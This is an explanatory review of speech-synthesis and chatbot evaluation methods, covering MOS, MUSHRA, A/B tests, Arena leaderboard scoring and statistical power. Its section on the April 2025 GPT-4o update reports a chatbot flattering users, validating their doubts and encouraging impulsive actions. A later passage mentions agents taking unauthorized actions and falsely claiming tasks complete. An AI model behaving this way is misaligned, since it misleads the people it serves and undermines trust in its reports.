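The three Tacotron 2 papers tested different clips, but scores can also vary widely when the clips are identical. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) ran more than ten MOS tests on the same 200 clips. The clips were 50 sentences, each read by the speech systems Tacotron 2, FastSpeech 2 and VITS, and by a human. Each clip got nine ratings per test. Tacotron 2's MOS ranged from 2.87 to 3.73 across the tests.

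Most of the raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, two websites where people do small paid tasks. These are the scores from five groups who all answered the same question, which was how natural, or human-sounding, each recording was:

| Raters | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, good work record | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| The same, and passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
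| Mechanical Turk, good work record, UK | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| Mechanical Turk, good work record, US | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| Prolific, US | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |

In the listening test in the second row, 90 workers heard ten pairs of clips, each with a human recording and a synthetic version, and picked the more natural one. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human recordings. Chiang and colleagues kept the 29 workers who chose the human recording in more than 70% of their pairs.

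This screening changed two conclusions. Tacotron 2 went from scoring slightly below FastSpeech 2 to scoring significantly above it, and VITS went from tying with the human recordings to trailing them by 0.2 points. Researchers using only the unscreened ratings could have concluded that VITS sounds as natural as a person, when many of the raters may not have heard the difference or not have been listening. But the screening also makes human recordings more likely to win, because it selects raters who prefer them.

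Chiang and colleagues then varied the instructions given to raters on Prolific. VITS scored 3.98 when raters judged distortion, but 2.95 when they judged naturalness and had to consider fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise. It fell from best of the three systems to worst, although it came last by only 0.01 points. Tacotron 2 hardly changed, scoring 3.20 and 3.10. Perhaps VITS produces clean audio with less convincing intonation. But each instruction went to a separate group of only nine people, so some of the change may reflect differences between the raters.

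In *Stuck in the MOS pit*, Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) also had people rate the same clips while varying the size of the steps on the scale and what raters had to judge. Both changes affected the scores of some systems. When the scale has half points, a rater who hesitates between 4 and 5 can answer 4.5, so even the step size can shift an average.

Readers often can't tell how a team set up its listening test. Kirkland and colleagues surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022 and found that most did not report the labels, steps or instructions. In many cases it was unclear whether raters had judged naturalness or overall quality. Chiang and colleagues looked at 80 papers from a 2022 conference and found that none gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the test under the same conditions.

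A sentence's score also depends on the speech around it. *Assessing the Quality of Long-Form Synthesized Speech* (Kenter, 2019) describes a Google study in which people rated sentences from news articles in three ways: alone, after some context that they heard but did not rate, and as part of a whole paragraph that got one score. The average scores differed significantly between all three, even for human speech. The differences were small for human speech and larger for synthetic speech, which was rated least natural in whole paragraphs.

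Paragraphs did not reliably score about as badly as their worst sentence, though the researchers had expected them to. A model trained to predict a paragraph's score from the scores of its sentences was also unreliable. So a high mean opinion score for isolated sentences is weak evidence that a voice will read an article or a book well.

### Saturation among the best systems

The scale stops at 5, so a rater who has given one clip a 5 can only give the same score to a slightly better one, and the average doesn't reflect the difference. As systems improve, more of their clips are rated 5 and the systems become harder to tell apart. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Towards Responsible Evaluation for Text-to-Speech*, say this ceiling effect now obscures differences between high-performing systems. They rely on earlier work for this claim and report no new listening test.

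Bailly and colleagues cite the most recent Blizzard Challenge, where raters who scored isolated sentences one at a time could no longer tell the best synthetic speech from human recordings. When they compared versions of the same sentence more closely, they still heard weaknesses in the synthetic ones that the five-point test was too coarse to register.

A tie in mean opinion score is poor evidence that two systems are equally good. Cooper and colleagues ask reviewers to be careful with claims of "equivalence" based on a test that found no significant difference. A tie can also come from inattentive or unskilled raters. In Chiang and colleagues' study, American workers on Mechanical Turk gave all three systems scores between 3.73 and 3.79, well below the top of the scale, while scores from raters in the UK differed by half a point across the same systems.

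Experimenters can recover some of the lost detail. Cooper and colleagues suggest using difficult test sentences, or clips for which the systems' versions differ most acoustically. Both choices make differences easier to find but make the test less typical of what users hear. Cooper and Yamagishi recommend keeping the range of quality in a test narrow, although this lowers the scores of the weakest systems. They found 25 significantly different pairs among the top 11 systems in both of their smallest tests, and think these may be all the differences people can perceive.

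### MUSHRA as a remedy

ADAPT's summary recommends more robust methods such as MUSHRA until researchers develop better ones. Cooper also says that MUSHRA-style tests and A/B comparisons distinguish between systems better than MOS tests do. Raters hear the versions side by side, and in MUSHRA-style tests they can record small differences on sliders from 0 to 100.

MUSHRA scores are still relative to the other clips in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment that kept the same anchors, which are deliberately degraded clips meant to help raters use the scale consistently, but changed the other clips. Scores shifted depending on whether the test contained more good clips or more bad ones. Speech synthesis tests usually lack proper anchors, so raters have even less to help them rate consistently.

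The labelled reference is also a problem when raters judge synthetic speech. Raters should mark an audio codec down for any audible difference from the original, but a synthetic voice that reads the sentence differently may be just as good or better.

In *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024, revised 2025), a large study of Hindi and Tamil speech, raters penalized clips for differing from the reference recording, even though the aim was to judge how good the speech was. This bias is most serious for the best systems, because a clip can't get credit for improving on the reference if raters score it by resemblance. The ITU's rule of excluding raters who often score a hidden copy of the reference below 90 may make things worse, because in a speech synthesis test it could exclude people who honestly prefer some synthetic versions.

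The study also included a version of the test without a labelled reference. With no recording to match, raters have no reason to mark down a different but valid reading. But they also lack a fixed example of what a high score should sound like, so their scores depend more on the other clips in the test.

Bailly and colleagues object more broadly to using human recordings as the standard. A recording is a fixed performance, but people adapt their speech to the listener and the situation. A voice that matches a recording of someone reading aloud may still be unsuitable for conversation.

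### Ranking clearly different systems

MOS tests are much better at separating systems that differ widely than systems that are close in quality. In the original BVCC test, about three quarters of the 17,391 pairs of systems differed significantly, but only 2 of the 55 pairs among the top 11 did. The three older systems in Le Maguer and colleagues' test kept their order although their scores dropped by a full point. In Chiang and colleagues' tests, changes in recruitment and instructions altered the ranking of the three synthetic voices, but the human recordings came first every time except for one tie with VITS.

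A mean opinion score can support a claim that one system sounded clearly better than another when the same kind of raters answered the same question about the same sentences in the same test. If the gap is only 0.1 points, readers also need to know how much it would vary if the test were repeated.

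## What an A/B test can and cannot show

An A/B preference test avoids some problems of the five-point scale. Raters don't have to decide what separates "good" from "excellent", and they can still choose between two clips that both deserve a 5. The result is a win rate, such as 55% for system A over system B.

### What a 55% win rate means

A 55% win rate for A means that a particular group of raters chose A in 55% of their comparisons between particular outputs from A and B. In Thurstone's model, a quality gap of 0.13 produces a 55% win rate, while a gap of 1 produces 84%. In a small test, chance alone can produce a 55% win rate even if the two systems are equally popular. *MOS vs. AB* (Finkelstein and Clark, 2023) repeated MOS and A/B tests to see which gives more consistent results.

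The win rate doesn't show whether either system is good. If system A garbles a third of its sentences and system B garbles half, A will probably win, even though neither is good enough to use.

An A/B test also doesn't show how large the difference is, because every choice counts the same. Suppose 20 raters hear two voices read the instructions for a medicine. Eleven find A slightly better (+1) because it sounds warmer, and nine find it much worse (−3) because it slurs the dose. A wins the A/B test with 55%, so a developer who saw only the win rate would choose it, but its average rating (CMOS) is (11 × 1 − 9 × 3) / 20 = −0.8.

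The cause of the preference is often unclear too. If a team changes the voice, the pauses and the vocoder at once, a win shows only that raters preferred the combination, and one of the changes may have made the speech worse. To find out which change helped, the team has to test each one separately.

A win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose chatbot A wins 90% of comparisons on short questions and 20% on long ones. If half the test questions are short, A's overall win rate is 55%. But if only a fifth of users' actual questions are short, A would win 34% of comparisons on them. And since raters usually judge one answer or one short clip, the test can't show whether they would still prefer A after a month of use.

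### Forced choice and ties

The same opinions can give different win rates depending on how a team handles ties. Suppose 30 of 100 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 have no preference.

| What the team does with the 50 undecided raters | Figure for A |
|---|---|
| Makes them choose, and they split evenly | 55% |
| Counts each tie as half a win for both systems | 55% |
| Leaves ties out | 60% |
| Reports wins and ties together | 80% |
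| Reports only outright wins | 30% |

A forced choice would also give A 55% if 55 of 100 raters strongly preferred A and the other 45 strongly preferred B. Replacing B with A would then annoy 45 raters. In the example above, it would annoy at most 20, and half the raters wouldn't mind either way.

Forcing a choice can reveal slight preferences that raters would not report if they could call a tie. The HelpSteer2-Preference data showed that people can consistently prefer one of two answers that have the same score. A tie button also lets careless raters avoid comparing the answers. But without one, raters who have no preference must still pick an answer. If A is always on the left and all 50 undecided raters click left, A gets 80%. Counterbalancing the positions brings the figure back to 55%, but the result still doesn't show that half the raters had no preference.

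Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechCritic*, used both formats in one test. Raters heard an English recording and two versions of the same line in Japanese or Spanish, most of them synthetic. They had to say which version was better overall. They then compared the two on speaker match, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, and could call a tie on each. Three people judged most of the pairs, which gave these overall verdicts:

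| Language and set | All three agreed | Two against one | Share unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, development | 180 | 122 | 60% |
| Japanese, test | 160 | 116 | 58% |
| Spanish, development | 139 | 153 | 48% |
| Spanish, test | 136 | 156 | 47% |

Three people flipping coins would all agree 25% of the time, so the raters did much better than chance. Based on these counts, two raters picked at random would choose the same clip about 73% of the time for Japanese and 65% for Spanish. If a team records only the majority's choice for each pair, the results don't distinguish a 2–1 vote from a 3–0 vote.

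Raters often heard no clear difference between the two outputs on individual qualities. In the Japanese test set, the majority called a tie on audio faults in 88% of pairs, on pronunciation in 70%, on speaker match in 52%, on timing in 40% and on emotion in 25%. The overall winner of a pair may therefore have been better on only one or two of these qualities.

The forced choices don't seem to have been arbitrary, though. Huo and colleagues added up each clip's votes on the five qualities, weighted equally, and the totals correctly predicted the overall winner for 93% of the Japanese development pairs and 83% of the Spanish ones. But raters chose the overall winner before they judged the separate qualities, so some may have adjusted their later answers to fit that choice. An experimenter could measure this effect by having half the raters answer in the opposite order.

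### Comparisons and scores from the same raters

It is hard to tell from separate studies whether comparisons give better results than scores, because the raters and the material also differ. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept both constant. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings for each of three genres. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same five criteria, with ties allowed.

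The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when all the rankings are identical. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

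Part of the advantage for comparisons could come from the larger number of judgements, since each expert gave 50 scores for each quality but made 612 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal numbers of judgements and still found an advantage for comparisons. The five-point scale may also have lowered agreement, because an expert scoring 50 paintings on it has to give many of them the same grade.

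Comparisons ranked the paintings but didn't show how good any of them were, since a mediocre painting can win most of its comparisons if the others are worse. So Zhao and colleagues chose paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on and used them as reference points to place the comparison results on the 1-to-5 scale. The scores from the two statistical methods they tried differed by 0.157 on average with the reference paintings and by 0.282 without them, so the choice of method had more influence on the final scores when there were no reference paintings.

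The advantage of comparisons is less clear for speech. *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs* (Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues, 2024) reused clips from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge to run new MOS, A/B and best-worst tests, and concluded that the three formats were broadly equally valid. MOS is popular but may not be the fastest or easiest format for raters. Best-worst scaling has theoretical advantages, but the raters seemed to like it less.

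These findings don't necessarily conflict. A person can look at two paintings side by side but has to hear two clips one after the other and remember the first, which may reduce the benefit of comparing. Speech systems from 2013 also probably differed enough that any rating format could distinguish them. Comparisons may have a larger advantage with today's best systems, where many clips would get a 5.

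### When majorities form a cycle

If A beats B and B beats C, it seems safe to assume that A would beat C. But this can fail even when every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three voices like this:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer voice A to voice B, so A wins that test with 67% of the votes. B beats C with the same share because groups 1 and 2 prefer it, and C beats A with the same share because groups 2 and 3 prefer it. Each voice beats one rival and loses to the other, a paradox that the French mathematician Condorcet described in the 18th century.

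No ranking can represent these results. If raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three voices the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. A team that never tests A against C could conclude that A is the best, even though two thirds of the raters prefer C to A.

The ranking can also depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose raters compare A with B 300 times and the other two pairs 30 times each, and each pair still splits two to one. The fitted scores now put A first, C second and B last, although B beats C two times out of three. This happens because B's many losses to A lower its score.

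### How a voting leaderboard works

Public leaderboards for chatbots combine millions of A/B choices into one ranking. The best known is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots, and votes for one or calls a tie.

Arena ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model, which takes the strength of their opponents into account, instead of by plain win rates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) explains that under plain win rates, a chatbot that mostly faced weak opponents would look better than it was. The model can also rank two chatbots that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. It assumes that preferences don't form cycles.

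*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena calculates its scores. Arena counts each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each side. It then multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and shifts them so that an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, has 1,114 points. If 400 points represent odds of 10 to 1, as in chess ratings, a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points.

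### Style and length

Visitors to Arena choose their own prompts, so the votes cover many real uses. But they don't have to check an answer before they vote. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It claims that voters prefer impressive-looking answers to correct ones, and cites a winning answer that made up a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% figure is weak evidence, because the company has a commercial interest in expert ratings and some of the disagreements may be matters of taste.

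The operator can try to correct for style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model, much as statisticians do for home advantage in baseball. The term is the difference in length or formatting between the two answers, multiplied by a weight estimated from all the votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever chatbot wrote them, the weight accounts for that advantage, and the chatbots' scores no longer include it.

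The correction can remove too much, because a word count can't separate useful content from padding. The effect of style also varies by task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the operator went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

A developer can also tune a chatbot to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it had released to the public. The site's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The operator published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the site. The experimental version's votes were not evidence about the model that people could download, even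 if they accurately reflected what visitors liked.

### Choosing the best of many entries

A company can also gain points by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before it released Llama 4. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

Even identical versions of a model would get different scores, because they face different prompts, opponents and voters. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

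Arena replied that the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, but a company can benefit from noise if it can choose which score to publish. The ranges in this experiment are roughly ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. Among 27 equally good versions, the highest-scoring one would on average score a little over 20 points too high, or about two standard errors.

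The two sides also disagree about how much a company can gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

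New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but real differences between versions remain. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If Arena's visitors prefer the higher-scoring version, its lead will last. Arena sees testing several versions as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. But a company with 27 attempts can find the version that best suits Arena's visitors, while a rival with one attempt has to guess. The winner's lead may be smaller among people with other needs.

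Willison criticized an early reply in which the operator stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He argued that this doesn't address the incentive for companies to submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the one they release. The unpublished scores would also help outsiders judge how well a company builds models in general.

Large companies also get more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In one of their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

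### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked whether removing a very small share of the votes could change the top of a ranking. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the leader's advantage over a close rival. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the whole ranking, which confirmed each reversal they report, although the method can miss others.

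Removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena changed which model ranked first. The answers in the influential comparisons looked similar in content, so these may have been some of the harder ones to judge. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were harder to change this way, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert raters and carefully written prompts. Using AI judges instead of human voters did not make rankings more or less fragile overall.

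This result is less alarming than it may sound, because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose to remove the votes that would change the ranking most. How easily the ranking changes also depends on how close the scores are. If one chatbot beats another by 50,001 votes to 49,999, removing three of the winner's votes reverses the order, but the win rate stays within a hundredth of a percentage point of 50%. The two chatbots were practically tied before and after, so it would be a mistake to treat first place as evidence of a meaningful lead.

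### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena has changed several of its methods since these criticisms. In July 2025, it began giving less weight to comparisons that occur often, which reduces the influence of the schedule. In September, it began filtering out people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also now labels a model's score "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing before release, and keeps the label until enough new votes come in.

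Arena still allows the practice that Singh and colleagues most wanted to end. They recommended that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, lets all developers test multiple unreleased versions, as far as capacity allows. Arena sends the results to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a version during testing. The preliminary mark deals with lucky scores, but readers still can't see how many versions a company tried.

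In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from its one-to-one chats. It had been interrupting 10% of these chats to show the user answers from two randomly chosen models. It found that users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, and it added a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each bias. Arena discards the comparisons where users skip the vote, so this part of the data contains no ties.

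Arena now has leaderboards that rely less on votes. One that opened in June 2026 ranks AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) by signs such as whether users download the agent's files or have to repeat a request. In October it added an "Alignment Index", which tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims that a task is complete.

Measures of behaviour can mislead too. Until September 2026, the "steerability" score on Arena's agent leaderboard counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, while a model that was right the first time earned none. Arena then changed the score to take every turn into account.

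### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies that run their own chatbots can test a new version on some of their users before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

Before a release, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations and safety checks, and expert testers talked to the model. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. The company looked at how often these users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which answer they preferred in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used the product.

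The automatic evaluations of the April update mostly looked good, and users in the live test seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, but none of its release tests measured it.

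OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few testers felt uneasy about it. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, it was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

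The live test may have measured users' reactions correctly. People often enjoy an answer that agrees with them, and a thumbs up records that enjoyment, but not whether they later regret quitting a job or stopping a treatment. An average over many users can also hide rare but serious harm. If the new version pleases a few more people in every hundred but badly misleads one in ten thousand, its scores will go up.

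OpenAI's update included a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes helped make the model more agreeable. If so, OpenAI had partly trained the model to earn the same clicks it then used to evaluate the model. The update also combined several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so the live test couldn't show which of them was causing problems.

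OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good.

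## Whether a repeated test would give the same answer

If a test gives system A a 55% win rate, a repeat with different raters and outputs could give it 47%, even though both systems are the same. How often the winner changes depends partly on how many judgements the test collects.

### How many judgements a test needs

Suppose raters prefer system A with probability *p* and their judgements are independent. With *n* judgements, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.5/√*n* when *p* is close to 50%. A win rate is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

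The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant result when the preference is real. Researchers often aim for 80%, which requires the true win rate to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. The distance from 50% must then be 2.8 standard errors, or 1.4/√*n*, so

*n* = (1.4 / (*p* − 0.5))²

| True preference for A | Judgements needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 195 |
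| 55% | About 780 |
| 52% | About 4,900 |

When the true preference rate is half as far from 50%, detecting the preference takes four times as many judgements. The same rule applies to differences in mean opinion scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, a team needs about 1,570 independent ratings per system to detect a difference of 0.1 points.

A small test will usually miss a real preference, and when it does find one, it exaggerates the size. With 20 judgements, A has to win at least 15 for the result to be significant. If the true preference for A is 60%, A wins that many in about 13% of tests. The team then reports a win rate of 75% or more, and a repeat will probably give a lower one.

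Even a test of the right size can give a different answer when repeated. With 80% power, two runs both detect a real difference only 64% of the time, so a significant result followed by a non-significant one is weak evidence that the first was wrong. If a result only just reached significance and the true preference equals the measured one, a repeat of the same size has about a 50% chance of being significant.

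### Several ratings from one person

These calculations treat every rating as independent, but most raters judge many outputs. A harsh rater gives low scores to many clips, and someone who dislikes a voice will probably dislike it in every sentence.

Suppose *k* raters score *m* clips each. Let σ² be the variance of a single score, and ρ the share of that variance that comes from lasting differences between raters. Extra clips average out the rest of the variance, but only extra raters can average out this share:

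Variance of the mean = ρσ²/*k* + (1 − ρ)σ²/(*km*) = (σ²/(*km*)) · (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With *km* independent ratings, the variance would be σ²/(*km*). The other factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of ratings divided by the design effect.

For example, if 50 people each score 20 clips and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so their 1,000 ratings carry as much information as about 208 independent ones. In a preference test, 208 independent ratings would be enough to detect a 60% preference but far too few to detect a 55% preference.

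Asking the same people for more ratings barely helps. If each of the 50 raters scored 100 clips, the team would pay for 5,000 ratings but get an effective sample of only about 240. Spreading the original 1,000 ratings across 200 people, with five clips each, would give an effective sample of about 556.

Comparisons avoid part of this problem. A harsh rater who scores both systems lowers both averages, so the difference between them hardly changes. But a rater who likes one system's voice may favour that system in every pair, so those choices are not independent.

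### Google's repeat of 113 speech tests

At Google, Finkelstein, Clark, Joshua Camp and Tom Kenter repeated 113 speech tests to measure how much the results vary. The original tests ran between September 2021 and September 2022, and the repeats ran in October and November 2022. Each test collected one rating for each of about 1,000 clips or pairs of clips, and its repeat used the same clips and questions. About 60% of the tests were in varieties of English, and the rest were in six other languages.

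The team selected 40 comparisons of two systems for which Google had both an A/B test and a separate MOS test of each system. To avoid favouring either format, they chose ten comparisons where both formats had found a significant difference, ten where neither had, ten where only the A/B test had, and ten where only the MOS tests had.

They then correlated the original results with the repeats, both by value and by rank:

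| Result | Correlation of values | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A/B preference | 0.975 ± 0.02 | 0.809 ± 0.11 |
| Difference between two separate MOS tests | 0.835 ± 0.10 | 0.596 ± 0.21 |
| A single system's MOS | 0.956 ± 0.02 | 0.896 ± 0.05 |

A/B results repeated better than MOS differences when comparing two systems, though the evidence is weaker for ranks, where the two 95% confidence intervals overlap. Single MOS values repeated well, partly because quality varied widely across the whole collection of systems. The two systems in each comparison were usually close in quality, so random error was large relative to the difference between them. When the team paired each system A with a randomly chosen system B, the correlation of MOS differences rose to 0.945.

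The A/B tests asked raters for a grade from −3 to +3, as in a comparison mean opinion score (CMOS) test, so a test that records only the winner might give less repeatable results.

### Correcting the standard errors

The Google team also checked whether the standard errors from the original tests had predicted how far the repeats would differ. If a test has a standard error of *s*, two runs should differ by 2*s*/√π on average, or about 1.13*s*. The observed differences were much larger:

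| | MOS | A/B |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between a test and its repeat | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Difference predicted by the usual standard error | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Difference predicted by a clustered bootstrap | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| Difference predicted using the design effect | 0.068 | 0.046 |

The usual method underestimated the variation by a factor of 2.83 for MOS and 1.67 for A/B tests. The rounded figures above give slightly higher factors. If the errors follow a bell curve, an interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only about half the time for MOS and about 76% of the time for A/B tests.

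A clustered bootstrap nearly removes this error. An ordinary bootstrap draws 1,000 ratings at random from the original 1,000, returning each one before the next draw, and averages them. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the spread of the averages is the estimated standard error. The clustered version draws raters instead of ratings, and includes every rating made by each rater it draws.

Suppose four raters each score five clips. Two of them give every clip a 3, and the other two give every clip a 5. Resampling individual ratings produces a standard error of 0.22 because it treats all 20 ratings as independent. Resampling whole raters produces 0.5, which reflects that the ratings come from only four people.

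The clustered method gives larger errors because each person's ratings are similar to one another, rather than because it draws ratings in bigger groups. Finkelstein and Clark tested this by keeping the groups the same size but assigning ratings to them at random. The error estimates then fell to nearly the same values as those from the ordinary bootstrap.

The clustered errors also helped somewhat to predict which MOS tests would change most. Their rank correlation with the observed changes was 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the usual errors. They had no clear advantage for A/B tests. MOS tests with more raters changed less when repeated. The team found no significant link between the number of raters and the size of the change for A/B tests, so these may suit researchers who can't recruit many people.

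Both runs used the same clips, so the differences between them don't show how much results change when the sentences change. Some raters may also have taken part in both runs, which would make the results more alike. A team that repeats a test with new sentences and new raters should probably expect more variation than Google found.

### How many raters studies use

Wester and colleagues counted the raters in speech synthesis studies at Interspeech 2014, a major speech conference. Of 46 MOS and preference evaluations, 18 had ten raters or fewer and ten had 11 to 20. Only six had more than 50, and all six recruited raters online.

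To find out how many raters a test needs, researchers used results from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, in which 194 people scored ten synthetic voices and natural speech. They drew smaller groups of raters 1,000 times for each group size and compared each group's ranking with the ranking from all the raters. With groups of 30 paid native speakers in sound booths, the rank correlation for naturalness was above 0.98. The researchers note that this figure is somewhat inflated because the smaller groups' scores were also part of the full results.

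Volunteers who took the test online found fewer differences between systems than the same number of paid raters. Speech experts found many differences, but of all the groups, their rankings of how closely each voice resembled the original speaker agreed least with the overall ranking. Raters who detect more differences may therefore be a poor guide to what the public thinks.

The researchers recommend at least 30 raters and 150 judgements for each MOS, and considerably more for online tests. These minimums are for systems as varied as those in the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. With 150 independent ratings per system and a standard deviation of 1, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about a third of a point or more. The Blizzard raters scored every system, which makes differences somewhat easier to detect, but detecting a gap of 0.1 would still take many more ratings.

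Some newer research on text also uses small panels. ReproHum, a UK-funded project, had laboratories around the world repeat human evaluations. ReproHum and the related ReproNLP exercises covered 26 measurements, 14 of which had originally come from seven or fewer raters. The organizers chose these experiments partly for variety, so the proportion may not be typical.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

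If 12 of 20 raters choose A, the result is not statistically significant. The true share of people who prefer A could be 50%, but it could easily be 65%, and the test is too small to distinguish these possibilities. A team that wanted to claim the two outputs were equally good could make a non-significant result more likely by recruiting even fewer raters.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting ratings, the team chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It then has to show that the true difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. With a measured difference *d* and a standard error *s*, the common version requires

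(*d* + Δ) / *s* > 1.645 and (Δ − *d*) / *s* > 1.645

Each condition is a one-sided test at the 5% level. Together they require the whole 90% confidence interval, *d* ± 1.645*s*, to fit inside the margin. A smaller test has a wider interval, so it is less likely to pass. If the team only wants to show that a synthetic voice is no worse than a recording, it can drop the second condition.

The choice of margin matters most, and statistics can't determine it. An audiobook publisher might accept a difference that few listeners notice, but a researcher who claims an improvement of 0.06 can't consistently treat a difference of 0.10 as negligible.

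### The claim of human-level speech

In *NaturalSpeech*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022) claimed the first synthetic speech of human-level quality on LJSpeech, a collection of recordings by one English speaker. They defined human-level quality as no statistically significant difference from human recordings on a test set. To guard against weak tests, they also asked for at least 50 sentences, more than 20 native-speaking raters per sentence, and a comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) close to zero.

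The NaturalSpeech paper's own test used 50 sentences with 20 raters each. The comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) between NaturalSpeech and the recordings was −0.01 with a *p*-value of 0.69, so the difference was far from significant. The mean opinion scores were also nearly equal, at 4.56 for NaturalSpeech and 4.58 for the recordings.

The same study shows how much the result depends on the test. In a MOS test, VITS, an older system, scored 4.49 and the recordings scored 4.52, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.24). By the definition alone, VITS had reached human level. But when raters compared the clips directly, VITS had a CMOS of −0.19, and the difference was highly significant. Tan and colleagues used this result to argue for CMOS. An even more sensitive test might also find a difference between NaturalSpeech and the recordings.

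An equivalence test needs a standard error, and none was reported for the CMOS result. The *p*-values for the older systems suggest a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.05. *VITS2* (2023), which describes a successor to VITS, gives CMOS intervals of ±0.105 and ±0.125 in its own tests. If these are 95% intervals, they imply standard errors of about 0.05 to 0.06. The true standard error could be higher if the calculation ignores that each rater judged several clips, as Google's did.

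There are two natural candidates for the margin in the study. One is 0.19, the gap with which VITS failed. The other is 0.06, the drop when the researchers removed one component of NaturalSpeech. They treated that drop as evidence that the component was useful.

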